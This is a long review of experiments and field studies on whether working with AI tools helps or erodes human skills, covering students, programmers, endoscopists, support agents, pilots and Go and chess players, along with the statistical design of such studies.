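Ana could score 69 only with the AI, even when the interface made her write down her reasons. A withdrawal test shows what people can do without AI after a period of using it. Researchers randomly assign people to practise a task with or without AI, then give everyone the same test without it. Because the assignment is random, a difference between the groups' test scores measures the effect of practising with AI.

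The measured effect of AI depends on what the comparison group did. If that group practised with textbooks, a lower score in the AI group means that people learned less from AI than from textbooks, not that they learned nothing. Most of these experiments last only an hour or two and teach a new skill, so they measure whether AI interferes with learning. The loss of a skill built up over years takes much longer to observe.

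It can be hard to stop the control group from using AI. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports that in a trial run of the coding experiment at Anthropic, 35% of the control group used AI anyway. After stricter warnings, about 25% still did. The researchers switched to another recruitment website and checked screen recordings. Secret AI use during practice makes the two groups more alike, and during the test it means the scores no longer measure unaided ability.

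### Experiments that found a loss or no gain

One withdrawal test was the school experiment in which students with unrestricted access to GPT-4 later scored 17% lower. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, it took place in about fifty classes at a large Turkish high school in autumn 2023. Students spent four 90-minute sessions on topics that made up about 15% of the term's mathematics. The control group practised with textbooks and notes, another group used a program much like ordinary ChatGPT, and the rest used an AI tutor that gave hints designed by teachers.

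Tsipursky (2026) reports in *When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It* that practice scores were 48% higher with the plain chatbot than in the control group and 127% higher with the tutor. However, students who used the tutor showed no clear gain on the exam, which they took alone. *On-Premises Multi-Course RAG Tutoring for Business Education* (2026) likewise warns against treating the absence of harm as evidence of better learning.

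*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani et al., 2024) suggests that students used the plain chatbot as a "crutch". The harm is smaller than the 17% figure may imply. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) puts the tutor's exam advantage over the plain chatbot at 0.18 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the average student with the tutor did better than about 57% of the students with the chatbot.

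Shen and Tamkin found a much larger difference among their 52 programmers. The programmers had up to 35 minutes to write two short programs using Trio, a library of ready-made code that none of them had used before. One group could ask a chatbot running on GPT-4o, which was able to write both programs correctly. On a quiz taken afterward without AI, that group averaged 50% and the others averaged 67%. They also report the gap as 4.15 points on a 27-point quiz, which is closer to 15 percentage points than 17. With so few people, the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 1.3 standard deviations.

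The AI group was not significantly faster, partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes in total writing questions to the chatbot. The largest gap in quiz scores was on finding errors in code. People without AI had run into more errors while programming and had to fix them themselves, which Shen and Tamkin think is how they learned.

The researchers also watched the screen recordings and sorted 24 people in the AI group by how they had used it:

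| Use of the AI | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked a question or two, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
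| Repeatedly had it check or fix their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

The 12 people who asked for explanations or asked about concepts averaged 69%, about the same as people without AI. The other 12 averaged 33%. People chose how to use the AI, so those who asked for explanations may have scored higher because they were better programmers or more interested in Trio. The 86% comes from only two people.

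Liu, Christian and colleagues recruited 1,222 people online for the three experiments in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*. One tested reading comprehension, and the other two used fraction problems such as (7/8 − 1/2) × 5/6. People in the AI group had GPT-5 in a sidebar, already loaded with the solutions, so they could type "answer?" and copy the result. After 11 or 12 problems the sidebar disappeared without warning, and everyone was given three more problems to do alone. People could skip any problem without penalty, and the researchers treated skipping as a sign of giving up.

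| Final three problems | Solved after AI use | Solved by control group | Skipped after AI use | Skipped by control group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, original version (354 people) | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, revised version (667 people) | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading (201 people) | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The original version probably kept more people who were bad at fractions in the AI group than in the control group. The researchers excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems, but people in the AI group could pass by copying answers. Together with an attention check, this rule removed 26% of the control group and only 3% of the AI group. In the revised version, the researchers instead excluded people based on a short test that everyone took before anyone had AI. The gap in problems solved fell from 17 points to 6, and the difference in skipping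 was no longer statistically significant.

In the revised version, 61% of the AI group said they had mainly asked for answers, and they solved 65% of the final problems. Those who had asked for hints solved 76%, close to the control group's 77%. People who said they hadn't used the AI at all solved 89%, 12 points more than the control group, who had also practised without AI. People who choose not to use an AI therefore probably differ from those who do, even though the groups had similar scores on the three easy problems at the start. Some of the poor performance of people who asked for answers may likewise come from differences that existed before they used the AI.

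*Generative AI and the Temporary Upskilling of Knowledge Workers* (Wiles, Krayer and colleagues, Nature Human Behaviour) found neither a loss nor a gain. The researchers gave consultants at Boston Consulting Group data-science tasks outside their usual work. Half had a short training session on ChatGPT, and half on Google and websites such as Stack Overflow, where programmers answer each other's questions. Each person attempted two of three 90-minute tasks, which involved writing code, judging statistical analyses and predicting football results.

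Of the 986 consultants assigned to a group, 487 finished both tasks. Those with ChatGPT scored 49 percentage points higher on coding, 20 on statistics and 17 on prediction. Everyone then answered technical questions without ChatGPT, and the ChatGPT group did no better than the others. Wiles and colleagues compare the AI to an exoskeleton, which makes people stronger only while they wear it.

With 487 people, the trial would probably have detected a difference of about a quarter of a standard deviation, so a large lasting advantage is unlikely. But the test was crude. It had only five questions, as Wiles, Krayer and colleagues describe in *GenAI as an Exoskeleton*, an earlier version of the paper. One question asked for the probability of three heads in three coin tosses, which many consultants must have known already. The surveys beforehand asked people to rate their coding skills but did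 not test them, so both groups could have learned a lot or nothing.

Using ChatGPT also didn't teach the consultants what it could do. For each of four problems it couldn't solve, they afterwards rated its chance of success 5 to 10 points higher than the control group did.

### Experiments in which AI improved later unaided work

The experiment by Contractor and Reyes, in a paper updated in October 2026, is among the best evidence that AI can help people learn. In spring 2025, 211 students at Middlebury College in the United States had up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay on it. Half could use ChatGPT or any other AI, while the others could use the web and the library but no AI. Supervisors in the room watched for cheating.

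The students who had been allowed AI scored 7.2 percentage points (0.28 standard deviations) higher than the others on a test without AI immediately afterwards. A week later, they were still ahead by 3.9 points (0.21 standard deviations), and they also wrote slightly better essays without AI, by 0.24 standard deviations. Neither result from a week later quite reached the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.068 for the test and 0.083 for the essays).

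Cheating may explain part of the immediate gain, because more students in the AI group admitted to breaking the rules during the first test. Leaving out the rule-breakers lowers the gain to between 0.15 and 0.27 standard deviations, depending on how the researchers identify them. Nobody broke the rules in the later session, so cheating on the test can't explain the result there.

A longer trial in Sierra Leone, described by Contractor and Reyes, also found a gain. The LearnLM Team randomly assigned 48 mathematics classes to have normal lessons or to use a guided-learning feature of Google's Gemini in half of their weekly lessons. After eight weeks, the Gemini classes scored 0.26 standard deviations higher than the other classes on a test taken without AI. The analysis covers 1,423 of the 1,763 students enrolled.

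Smaller trials had similar results. At Wuhan University, 187 dental students spent a week learning from videos how to operate, and half of them also used ChatGPT. The ChatGPT group scored 0.67 standard deviations higher on an unaided exercise in virtual reality. In Cyprus, dental students who had used ChatGPT for an assignment scored 0.52 standard deviations higher on a surprise exam than students who had searched the literature. *On-Premises Multi-Course RAG Tutoring for Business Education* also cites an experiment by Kestin and colleagues in university physics, where students learned more from a specially designed AI tutor than from classes built around active participation.

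Contractor and Reyes pooled 14 experiments other than their own and found an average gain of 0.19 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.08 to 0.29). This average combines plain chatbots with purpose-built tutors, and the control groups' activities ranged from reading notes to attending classes, so it doesn't predict what will happen when a particular school gives its students a chatbot.

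Among working adults, results differ on who benefits. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, it was people with less education who kept some of their gains once the AI was taken away. They answered two multiple-choice questions and explained the cause of a business problem as if their boss had asked. Contractor and Reyes cite a 2026 study by Autor and colleagues in which a drafting assistant improved the later unaided work of senior patent lawyers but not of junior ones. Perhaps the senior lawyers knew enough to learn from the drafts, but this is a guess.

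### What else could lower the score

People who score lower after using AI may have practised less because the AI did the exercises for them, but the score alone can't establish this. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) supports this explanation with data from millions of interactions on a commercial mathematics platform, covering almost three years after ChatGPT appeared. Students spent less time on the problems and learned less from them. The study was observational, so the researchers relied on differences in how easily AI could do each problem and whether anyone was supervising the student.

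Strömberg and colleagues found something similar among secondary-school students in China, according to Contractor and Reyes. The fall in exam scores was concentrated among AI users who finished their homework fastest. AI users who spent as long on homework as students without AI scored the same as those students. In the Middlebury experiment, both groups spent almost the same total time. Students who were allowed AI spent a smaller share of that time on writing, by about five percentage points on average, and more on other activities, mainly reading and searching. They also learned more than the group without AI. Much of the harm in other studies may therefore come from skipping practice.

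Suddenly losing the AI could also disrupt people for a few minutes, even if they learned as much as everyone else. In the revised fractions experiment, Liu and colleagues tried to account for this by also giving the control group a sidebar, with solutions to the first three problems, and removing it at the same point. The gap shrank, but the researchers had also changed the rule for excluding people, so we can't tell how much each change contributed. Losing a few worked solutions is also a much smaller disruption than losing an assistant that answers everything.

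A simple check is to give people several unscored problems after removing the AI and before starting the test. If the gap between the AI group and the control group came mostly from the disruption of losing the AI, it should then be smaller. Researchers could also add a group that uses AI for something unrelated, such as planning a holiday, and loses it before taking the same fractions test. If this group had practised fractions as much as the control group, missed practice couldn't explain a low score.

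Lower motivation is harder to separate from lower ability. Liu and colleagues suggest that when an AI answers in seconds, working alone starts to feel slow and tiring. The skipped problems are some evidence for this. But in all three of their experiments, the extra skipped problems would explain only about half of the difference in problems solved, even if people could have solved every one of them. The rest came from wrong answers, although unmotivated people may also answer carelessly.

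Paying people for correct answers may affect whether a loss appears. Liu and colleagues told people that their payment didn't depend on getting answers right, and Shen and Tamkin paid everyone a flat $150. Contractor and Reyes gave students a lottery ticket for each correct answer, and the experiment on education gaps also rewarded performance on the unaided questions. Neither of these last two experiments found a loss. They differed from the others in many other ways, so this is only a hint, but it would be easy to test by offering a random half of participants money for correct answers. If the loss disappeared in that half, the AI would have reduced participants' willingness to try without reducing their ability. An employer might still care about that, but retraining would be the wrong remedy.

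### Testing later, and with new kinds of problem

A test given straight after practice can overstate harm, because disruption and tiredness may wear off by the next day. It can also overstate gains, because people may soon forget facts they have just read. A delayed test, given days or months later, shows which differences remain.

Few of the experiments include a delayed test. Liu and colleagues tested people only once, immediately after removing the AI, and say they don't know whether the effects last for hours or days. The four-week study of misinformation found at least partial recovery between sessions, so an immediate drop is weak evidence of lasting harm. But Liu and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Barcaui in which undergraduates who had used AI for coursework showed a lasting decline in performance.

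A delayed test can also show a difference that an immediate test did not. In an experiment by Kazemitabaar and colleagues, 69 children and teenagers learned to program over ten sessions, with or without OpenAI's Codex. Codex users did far better during training but no better on an unaided test immediately afterwards. A week later, they were 0.41 standard deviations ahead at modifying code, although the evidence for this difference is weak.

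People may not come back for a delayed test, or may study before it. Contractor and Reyes paid students $50 for attending both sessions and $5 for attending only one, and 97% returned. They didn't tell students there would be another test, and only 5% looked up anything about their topic during the week between sessions.

A transfer test uses a kind of problem that people didn't practise. Someone who has practised subtracting fractions might have to work out how much flour is left after making two recipes. They have to recognise for themselves that the problem needs subtraction, so remembering the steps isn't enough. A person who copied the AI's method may do well on familiar problems but fail the transfer test.

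The experiments differ in how closely the test resembled the practice. Liu and colleagues tested people on more fraction problems of the same general kind. Shen and Tamkin's programmers practised writing code, but their quiz covered concepts, reading code and finding errors. Shen and Tamkin chose these skills because people need them to supervise AI-written code. In their second essay, the Middlebury students answered a different question on the same topic as the first.

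Suppose that two groups of students practise a method, one with AI and one without, and get these scores on unaided tests:

| Unaided test | Practised with AI | Practised without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar problems, same day | 80% | 80% |
| Familiar problems, one month later | 70% | 75% |
| New kind of problem, one month later | 40% | 60% |

In this example, an experiment that ended on the first day would show no effect, and one that tested only familiar problems a month later would show a small one. Most of the harm is to students' ability to use the method without being told to, so only the transfer test would reveal it.

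### Why the results conflict

The best explanation is that some people use AI to get the work done and others use it to understand the work. The strongest evidence comes from experiments that give everyone the same AI and randomly steer some people towards learning from it. Contractor and Reyes found six such experiments, and in four of them steering raised later unaided scores, by 0.13 to 0.78 standard deviations. One of the four was the school experiment in Turkey, and the others used structured prompts, written guidance or a requirement to take notes.

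The other two experiments show that steering isn't always enough. In one, people learned no more from a tutor designed to support learning than from ordinary ChatGPT. In the other, written guidance led students to paste fewer questions into the AI but did not raise their exam scores. Stopping people from copying may not help much if they don't use the opportunity to think.

The students at Middlebury used ordinary ChatGPT and still gained on average, so special software isn't always necessary either. More than half of those allowed to use it asked it to explain concepts. A small minority, probably about six students, used it only to do the work for them. Their first essays scored 1.50 standard deviations above the control group's, but the essays they wrote alone a week later were no better than the control group's. Six students are too few to prove much, though their results fit the pattern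 among the programmers and the people doing fractions.

The instructions probably influenced how people used the AI. Contractor and Reyes told students that their main task was to learn the topic and that tests would follow. Shen and Tamkin told programmers to finish as fast as they could, and Liu and colleagues gave people an AI that already had the answers and no reward for learning. Each setup resembles some real situation, such as a student asking for explanations before an exam or a programmer asking for code to meet a deadline.

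The subject does not fully explain who gained and who lost. Most of the losses were in mathematics and programming, but the classes in Sierra Leone improved at mathematics. The gains included both facts and skills, since the Middlebury gains were in knowledge of a new topic and the Wuhan students improved at a practical skill.

The gains may also depend on the time limit. The Middlebury students had little else to do with their 35 minutes, and Contractor and Reyes caution that students elsewhere may use AI to finish sooner. Suppose a student learns 10 facts every half hour without AI and 12 with it. If her homework takes an hour without AI, she learns 20 facts. If AI lets her finish in 40 minutes and she stops there, she learns 16, even though she learns faster with it.

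## Tracking the skills of experienced workers over months and years

The experiments with learners taught people something new, so the participants had no long-held skill to lose. To detect deskilling, researchers need people who did a task well before the AI arrived, a record of how well they did it, and a test without AI after months or years of using it. Few employers would randomly deny half their staff a useful tool for that long, so researchers mostly rely on records of ordinary work. They can use these in several ways:

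- A before-and-after record compares people's unaided work before the AI arrived with their unaided work later. Often there is little unaided work left to record.
- Scheduled unaided sessions solve this problem by switching the AI off on certain days.
- Outages also force people to work without AI, and nobody can prepare for them. But they may be short, or come on unusual days.
- Staggered introduction gives the AI to some sites earlier than others, so the sites still waiting serve as a comparison.

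Suppose hospital A starts using AI in January and hospital B in July. Between autumn and spring, the share of cases in which doctors working without AI find a disease falls from 30% to 24% at A and from 31% to 29% at B. Whatever lowered B's figure by 2 points probably affected A too, so the AI accounts for about 4 of A's 6 points. This assumes that both hospitals' figures would have changed by the same amount without AI. Researchers can partly check this by seeing whether the two hospitals' figures moved together in earlier years.

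### The Polish colonoscopy study

In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera on a flexible tube and removes adenomas, which are growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of procedures in which the doctor finds at least one. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues combined a before-and-after record with scheduled unaided sessions in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025). In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced software that marks suspected growths on the doctor's screen. The software was on or off depending on the date, so doctors worked without it on some days. The researchers compared procedures done without AI in about the three months before and after the software arrived. They excluded the first 100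 procedures at each centre after its arrival so that doctors had time to get used to it. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged 27.6 years' experience.

| | Before the software | Afterwards, AI off | Afterwards, AI on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procedures | 795 | 648 | 734 |
| Adenoma detection rate | 28.4% | 22.4% | 25.3% |

The unaided rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Even with the AI on, doctors did no better than before it was introduced. Comparing only the last two columns would make the software appear to help by about 3 points. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that randomised trials may have overstated the software's benefit for this reason. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, replies that this is hard to support without knowing whether the doctors in each trial's control group had already been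 using AI.

Doctors found advanced adenomas, the kind more likely to become cancer, at about the same rate in both periods (0.062 per procedure before and 0.063 after). This is only mildly reassuring, because the estimate is too imprecise to rule out that the rate fell by nearly half.

### Criticisms and the authors' replies

Nobody randomly assigned doctors to start using AI, so other changes that winter could have lowered the detection rate. The share of patients who were men rose from 38% to 45%, which should have raised detection. But the median age fell from 62 to 59, which should have lowered it, since doctors found adenomas in 36% of patients aged 60 or over and 15% of younger ones. After the researchers adjusted for age group, sex and alarm symptoms such as bleeding, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower than before. However, the reason for the procedure was missing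 in more than a third of cases, so the adjustment can't fully account for changes in why people came.

Workload may also have changed. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, the computer scientist Venet Osmani noted that the number of colonoscopies had nearly doubled, from 795 to 1,382, and that tired or hurried doctors might find fewer growths. The paper attributes the increase mainly to Poland's suspension of its bowel-cancer screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from the waiting list. The study counted only diagnostic procedures, so the doctors' total workload may have grown much less. However, patients from a waiting list may differ from earlier patients. The researchers also had no data on how long doctors spent withdrawing the camera, which is when they search for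 growths. Those timings would have been the obvious way to check whether doctors were rushing, and Zhou considers their absence an important gap.

Osmani also doubted that doctors with decades of experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggested that their habits had changed instead. The paper similarly suggests that doctors who get used to AI become "less motivated, less focused, and less responsible" without it, and cites an experiment in which people's eyes moved less over the image when AI was on. Such a habit might disappear after a week of working without the software, whereas a lost skill would need retraining. Patients would be worse off either way, but a hospital could find out which had happened by switching the AI off for a month and checking whether detection recovered.

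In a letter published under the same title, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) offer another interpretation, which they call skill reallocation. Doctors may spend less effort on spotting growths, which the software does reliably, and more on exposing hidden parts of the bowel or deciding what to do about a growth. The letter recommends regular practice with the AI off, and separate records of performance with and without it.

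The Polish researchers have become more cautious. They told The Hospitalist that a fall at several centres and among most of the doctors pointed to a real change in behaviour. In their reply to the letters, they called the study hypothesis-generating and asked for trials to test whether the effect is real. They had also acknowledged in the paper that the large falls at the two centres with the highest starting rates could be regression to the mean, where a rate that is high partly by luck tends to be lower the next time, with or without AI.

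The fall also doesn't show how the same doctors would have performed without AI, because the study did not follow similar doctors who worked without it. If those doctors' rate had fallen to 25% over the same months, AI would account for a loss of only 2.6 points. If it had risen to 30%, AI would account for a loss of 7.6. The study therefore measured a decline in unaided competence, but not preserved competence.

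### How many procedures such a study needs

The power of a study is the probability that it will find a statistically significant difference when there is a real one of a given size. For two detection rates p₁ and p₂, the number of procedures needed in each period is roughly:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here 1.96 corresponds to the 5% significance level and 0.84 to 80% power. For a fall from 28.4% to 22.4%:

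n = 7.84 × (0.203 + 0.174) ÷ 0.06² ≈ 820

A smaller fall takes far more procedures. Detecting a drop of 3 points instead of 6 would take about 3,400 in each period.

The formula treats every procedure as independent, but doctors may react to AI differently. If the true change varies between doctors with a standard deviation of s, and k doctors each do the same number of procedures in both periods, then:

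variance of the measured change = [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ n + s² ÷ k

For 80% power, this variance can be no larger than (0.06 ÷ 2.8)², or 0.00046. Suppose s is 5 percentage points. With 19 doctors, the second term is 0.05² ÷ 19, or 0.00013, and n rises to about 1,150. With five doctors, the second term is 0.0005, which exceeds the limit, so no number of procedures would be enough. A hospital that wants to monitor its staff's skills may therefore need to pool its data with other hospitals.

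The Polish study compared groups of 795 and 648 procedures. Its power to detect a 6-point fall was about 75% if all the doctors reacted alike, and about 65% if their reactions varied with an s of 5 points. Studies with low power tend to overestimate the effects they find, because only the larger estimates reach significance. The true fall could easily be smaller than 6 points.

### Later colonoscopy studies

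*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a Norwegian trial that is the closest thing to a replication of the Polish study. Yuichi Mori worked on both. Thirteen doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies before AI was introduced, while using it, and after it was removed. The researchers recorded how often the doctors found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

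| | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The experienced doctors' detection rate was 1.1 percentage points lower after they stopped using the AI than before they started. The 95% confidence interval, calculated from the published counts without accounting for differences between doctors, runs from a fall of 4.9 points to a rise of 2.7. A lasting fall of 6 points is therefore unlikely in this group. The less experienced doctors found more polyps while they had the AI, but almost none of that gain remained after its removal once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients.

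Three of the six doctors improved and three got worse. One experienced doctor went from 14.3% before AI to 27.7% afterwards, and another went from 36.1% to 28.5%. The first did only 47 procedures in the last phase, so a hospital that judged her on these figures could easily mistake luck for skill.

Both studies may be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when the researchers measured their unaided work, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may fade after doctors stop using AI. Their trial can't confirm this because it didn't measure unaided work during the AI phase. The experienced Norwegian doctors also found no more polyps with the AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it much. The trial didn't count polyps under 5 millimetres, which could be the ones the Polish doctors became worse at finding.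 Like the Polish study, it had no comparison group that worked without AI throughout.

*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura et al., 2025) covers a longer period, three years in which half of the examination rooms at a Japanese hospital had AI. In the rooms without it, doctors who had started with high detection rates continued to improve, and the others showed no significant change. The researchers compared 4,712 similar patients but did not assign them to rooms at random. According to the editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, the team included developers of the software.

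The detection rate may also hide more important changes. *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter about the Japanese results, points out that doctors found larger adenomas and invasive cancers more often without AI than with it. The letter suggests that the software draws attention to trivial growths. Differences between the patients could also explain the result, but a study of doctors' skills should record what kinds of growth they find as well as how often they find one.

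### Outages in customer support

The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond used software failures to test how workers performed when an AI assistant was unavailable. They studied 5,172 customer-support agents at a large software firm that introduced the assistant in stages. During live chats, it suggested replies that agents could edit or ignore. Agents with the assistant resolved 15% more issues per hour on average, and Tsipursky reports that newer and less skilled agents gained the most. According to Business Data Solutions' summary of the study, *Brynjolfsson, Li & Raymond — Generative AI at Work* (2026), agents with two months' experience and the assistant did as well as agents with more than six months' experience and no assistant.

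The assistant sometimes stopped working. In contrast to what happened in Poland, agents who had used it were still more productive during these outages than they had been before they first got it. The lasting gain was larger among agents who had used it more and followed its suggestions more closely.

Agents also improve with ordinary experience. The staggered introduction helps account for this, because agents still waiting for the assistant show how much people improve without it. Some doubt remains because agents chose how closely to follow the suggestions, and those who followed them most may have been the most eager to learn. Outages may also have happened when customers had unusual problems.

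The evidence about experienced workers is much weaker. The gains that lasted through the assistant's outages are mainly evidence that newer workers learned something. The most skilled agents had less to learn from the assistant, and the quality of their chats fell slightly while they had it. This doesn't prove that they lost skill, since accepting mediocre suggestions would also lower quality.

A government ban can also cause an outage. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024) examined how Italy's sudden ban on ChatGPT in 2023 affected programmers on the code-sharing site GitHub. Less experienced programmers produced more and better code just after losing access, but the effect shrank over the following days. ChatGPT had been available for only about four months, so skills had little time to fade. The result probably reflects how useful ChatGPT then was for difficult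 programming. To measure lost skill, researchers would have to compare work during the ban with work from before ChatGPT existed.

### Manual flying

Airlines had automated much of flying decades before hospitals used AI. *Differences in Aircrew Manual Skills in Automated and Conventional Flight Decks* (Veillette, 1995) compared crews from highly automated aircraft with crews from older ones. When both flew by hand, the crews from automated aircraft strayed further from their assigned course.

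The Polish researchers cite a study of airline pilots as a parallel to their result. In *Flying the Needles*, Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016) had 126 randomly selected pilots fly a landing approach by hand in a simulator. Long-haul pilots flew less accurately than short-haul pilots. Recent practice predicted accuracy better than total flying experience did. But long-haul pilots also make far fewer landings, so automation is only one reason for their lack of practice. The Polish doctors, by contrast, kept doing colonoscopies throughout, and the software took over only part of the search.

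Some parts of a skill last longer than others. Casner, Geven and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation (*The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, 2014). Most could still scan the instruments and control the aircraft well by hand, even if they seldom practised. They had much more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display, working out the next step and recognising instrument failures. A test limited to handling the controls would not have detected these problems.

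These studies either compared groups of pilots or tested pilots only once, so none followed the same people from before automation to years afterwards. Together, they are still good evidence that unused skills fade, and regulators have acted on it. In 2013, the US Federal Aviation Administration encouraged airlines to have pilots fly by hand more often when conditions allowed, much as Bainbridge had recommended for industrial operators.

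### Go and chess players who trained with AI

Professional Go players have improved since AI overtook them. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. Strong programs later became available for anyone to train with. Tournament rules forbid players from consulting a program during a game, so every game tests their unaided skill, and the records go back decades.

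Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty*, used an AI to judge 5.8 million moves that professional Go players made between 1950 and 2021. For each move, they compared the player's chance of winning with the chance after the AI's preferred move. This comparison can show a general improvement, which results between human players can't, because one player's win is another's loss. Decisions became markedly better after AlphaGo. Players also made more previously unrecorded moves, and these were better than earlier novel moves.

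Memorised openings explain some of the improvement. In *How Does AI Improve Human Decision-Making?*, Choi, Kang and colleagues (2025) found the largest gains early in the game, when players can most easily repeat moves they have studied. They also found larger gains among younger players and in countries with more exposure to AI. This pattern makes it more likely that AI caused the improvement, but the researchers could not observe how each player trained.

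Chess programs helped people improve long before the programs could beat the world champion. In *Training with AI*, Gaessler and Piezunka (2023) used the gradual spread of early chess computers to compare players who had access with players who did not yet have it. The computers improved people's play by standing in for scarce human training partners. But the computers didn't make typical human mistakes, so people who trained with them didn't learn to exploit those mistakes. These results are for people playing alone, so they don't show how well people and programs play as a team.

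### AI that trains people and AI that does the task

A Go player who trains with AI chooses a move, sees what the program would have played, and then has to play the next tournament without it. The program gives her feedback and more practice. Colonoscopy software, by contrast, marks a growth while the doctor is still searching, so she may see the mark before finding the growth herself. She then gets less practice at the hardest part of the search and never learns whether she would have missed the growth.

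The customer-support assistant writes a reply before the agent has thought of one, but the agent can change it and see how the customer reacts. Tsipursky thinks this feedback may explain why agents learned while students who copied solutions did not, though no study has tested this directly. Incentives also differ. A professional Go player's income depends on playing well without AI, while a doctor whose hospital always runs the software may have little reason to keep up her unaided skill.

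The same software could guide a doctor's search or check it afterwards. A doctor could watch a recorded colonoscopy and mark the growths she sees before looking at the software's marks. In the Swedish breast-screening trial, radiologists read each image before they saw the areas that the AI had marked. To test whether this order protects skill, researchers could randomly assign experienced doctors to see the marks during their own search, see them afterwards, or work without AI. Testing all three groups without AI a year later would show whether doctors who searched first kept more of their skill than those who saw the marks straight away, and how both groups compared with the third.

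## How the team's advantage changes as AI systems improve

People's skills change, but the AI they work with usually changes faster. A complementarity result therefore applies only to the version of the AI that the researchers tested. Suppose doctors alone diagnose 70% of cases correctly, an AI alone 65% and the team 78%, so C is +8. A year later, a new version of the AI scores 85% alone and the team scores 83%. The team has improved by 5 points, but C has fallen to −2 because the AI alone has improved by 20.

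### What happened in chess

Chess players have worked with steadily improving machines for longer than almost anyone else. In June 1998, Garry Kasparov played Veselin Topalov in León, Spain, and each could consult a computer during the games. Chess for All Ages' *Chess of the Future -or- Chess of the Past?* (2010) lists four more such events in León, one each year from 1999 to 2002. Because both sides had a computer, these matches couldn't show whether a person with a computer was better than the computer alone.

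The freestyle tournaments came closer to a test. The PAL Group of Abu Dhabi sponsored eight of them on an internet chess server from 2005 to 2008. Entrants could combine people and programs however they liked, or let a program choose every move.

When four entrants were left in the first tournament, ChessBase's *Scintillating chess in the PAL-CSS Freestyle tournament* (2005) tentatively concluded that the strongest chess player in the world was a grandmaster with a computer. Four days later, two American amateurs won. ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005) gives their ratings as 1685 and 1398, which are ordinary for club players and far below a grandmaster's. They used three computers and beat teams of strong grandmasters.

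After amateurs using three computers won a chess tournament, Kasparov concluded that a weak player with a machine and a good process can beat a strong player with a machine and a worse process. Writers on AI have repeated this ever since. The tournament result is well documented, but it is weak evidence for Kasparov's conclusion, because a few games decided the winner and nobody can separate the effect of the amateurs' judgement from the benefit of having three computers.

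Better evidence comes from a comparison of ordinary, centaur and engine-only chess tournaments, published in 2023 by the management researchers Sebastian Krakowski, Johannes Luger and Sebastian Raisch. They found that skill at playing with an engine was unrelated, or even negatively related, to ordinary chess skill. This suggests that an employer couldn't pick good partners for an AI just by testing people without it. It doesn't prove that being good at chess makes someone a worse partner for an engine, because people choose which tournaments to enter.

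The 2005 tournament is also weaker evidence that teams could beat the best machines. Both entries from Hydra, a chess computer running on special hardware, went out before the quarter-finals (ChessBase, *Hydra misses the quarter-finals of Freestyle tournament*, 2005). Hydra was strong enough to win five games and draw one that month against Michael Adams, who was ranked seventh in the world (*The Year 2005 in Review*). But the freestyle rules allowed human help, so the results of Hydra's entries may not have been the machine's alone.

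Two years later, a machine playing by itself finished first among 112 entrants in the main section of the sixth tournament (Nickel, 2007, *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament*). It had 32 processors, so hardware may explain part of its success. An entry led by Vasik Rajlich, who wrote the chess program Rybka, won the final. ChessBase's *Rajlich wins Sixth PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament* also describes Nick Carlin, an English IT expert who let his engine play alone for six rounds of the main section and joined in for the last three. He drew a series of games and shared second place.

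The computer scientist Kenneth Regan compared teams and machines more systematically in *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, using a 2013 program, Stockfish 4, to judge the moves. He took 850 performances from the freestyle tournaments and about as many by computers alone from the same years. Teams had 85 of the 100 performances that most often matched Stockfish's preferred move. The teams' errors were slightly larger on average than the computers'.

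Much of the computers' lead on that second measure came from one series of matches, in which programs had two hours for their first 40 moves. The comparison was somewhat unfair to the freestyle teams, which had less time, but also unfair to the computers, because a team could consult several programs. A proper AI-alone condition would use the same programs and hardware, with an automatic rule for choosing between the programs. Without it, we can't tell from Regan's figures how much the people added, even in 2005.

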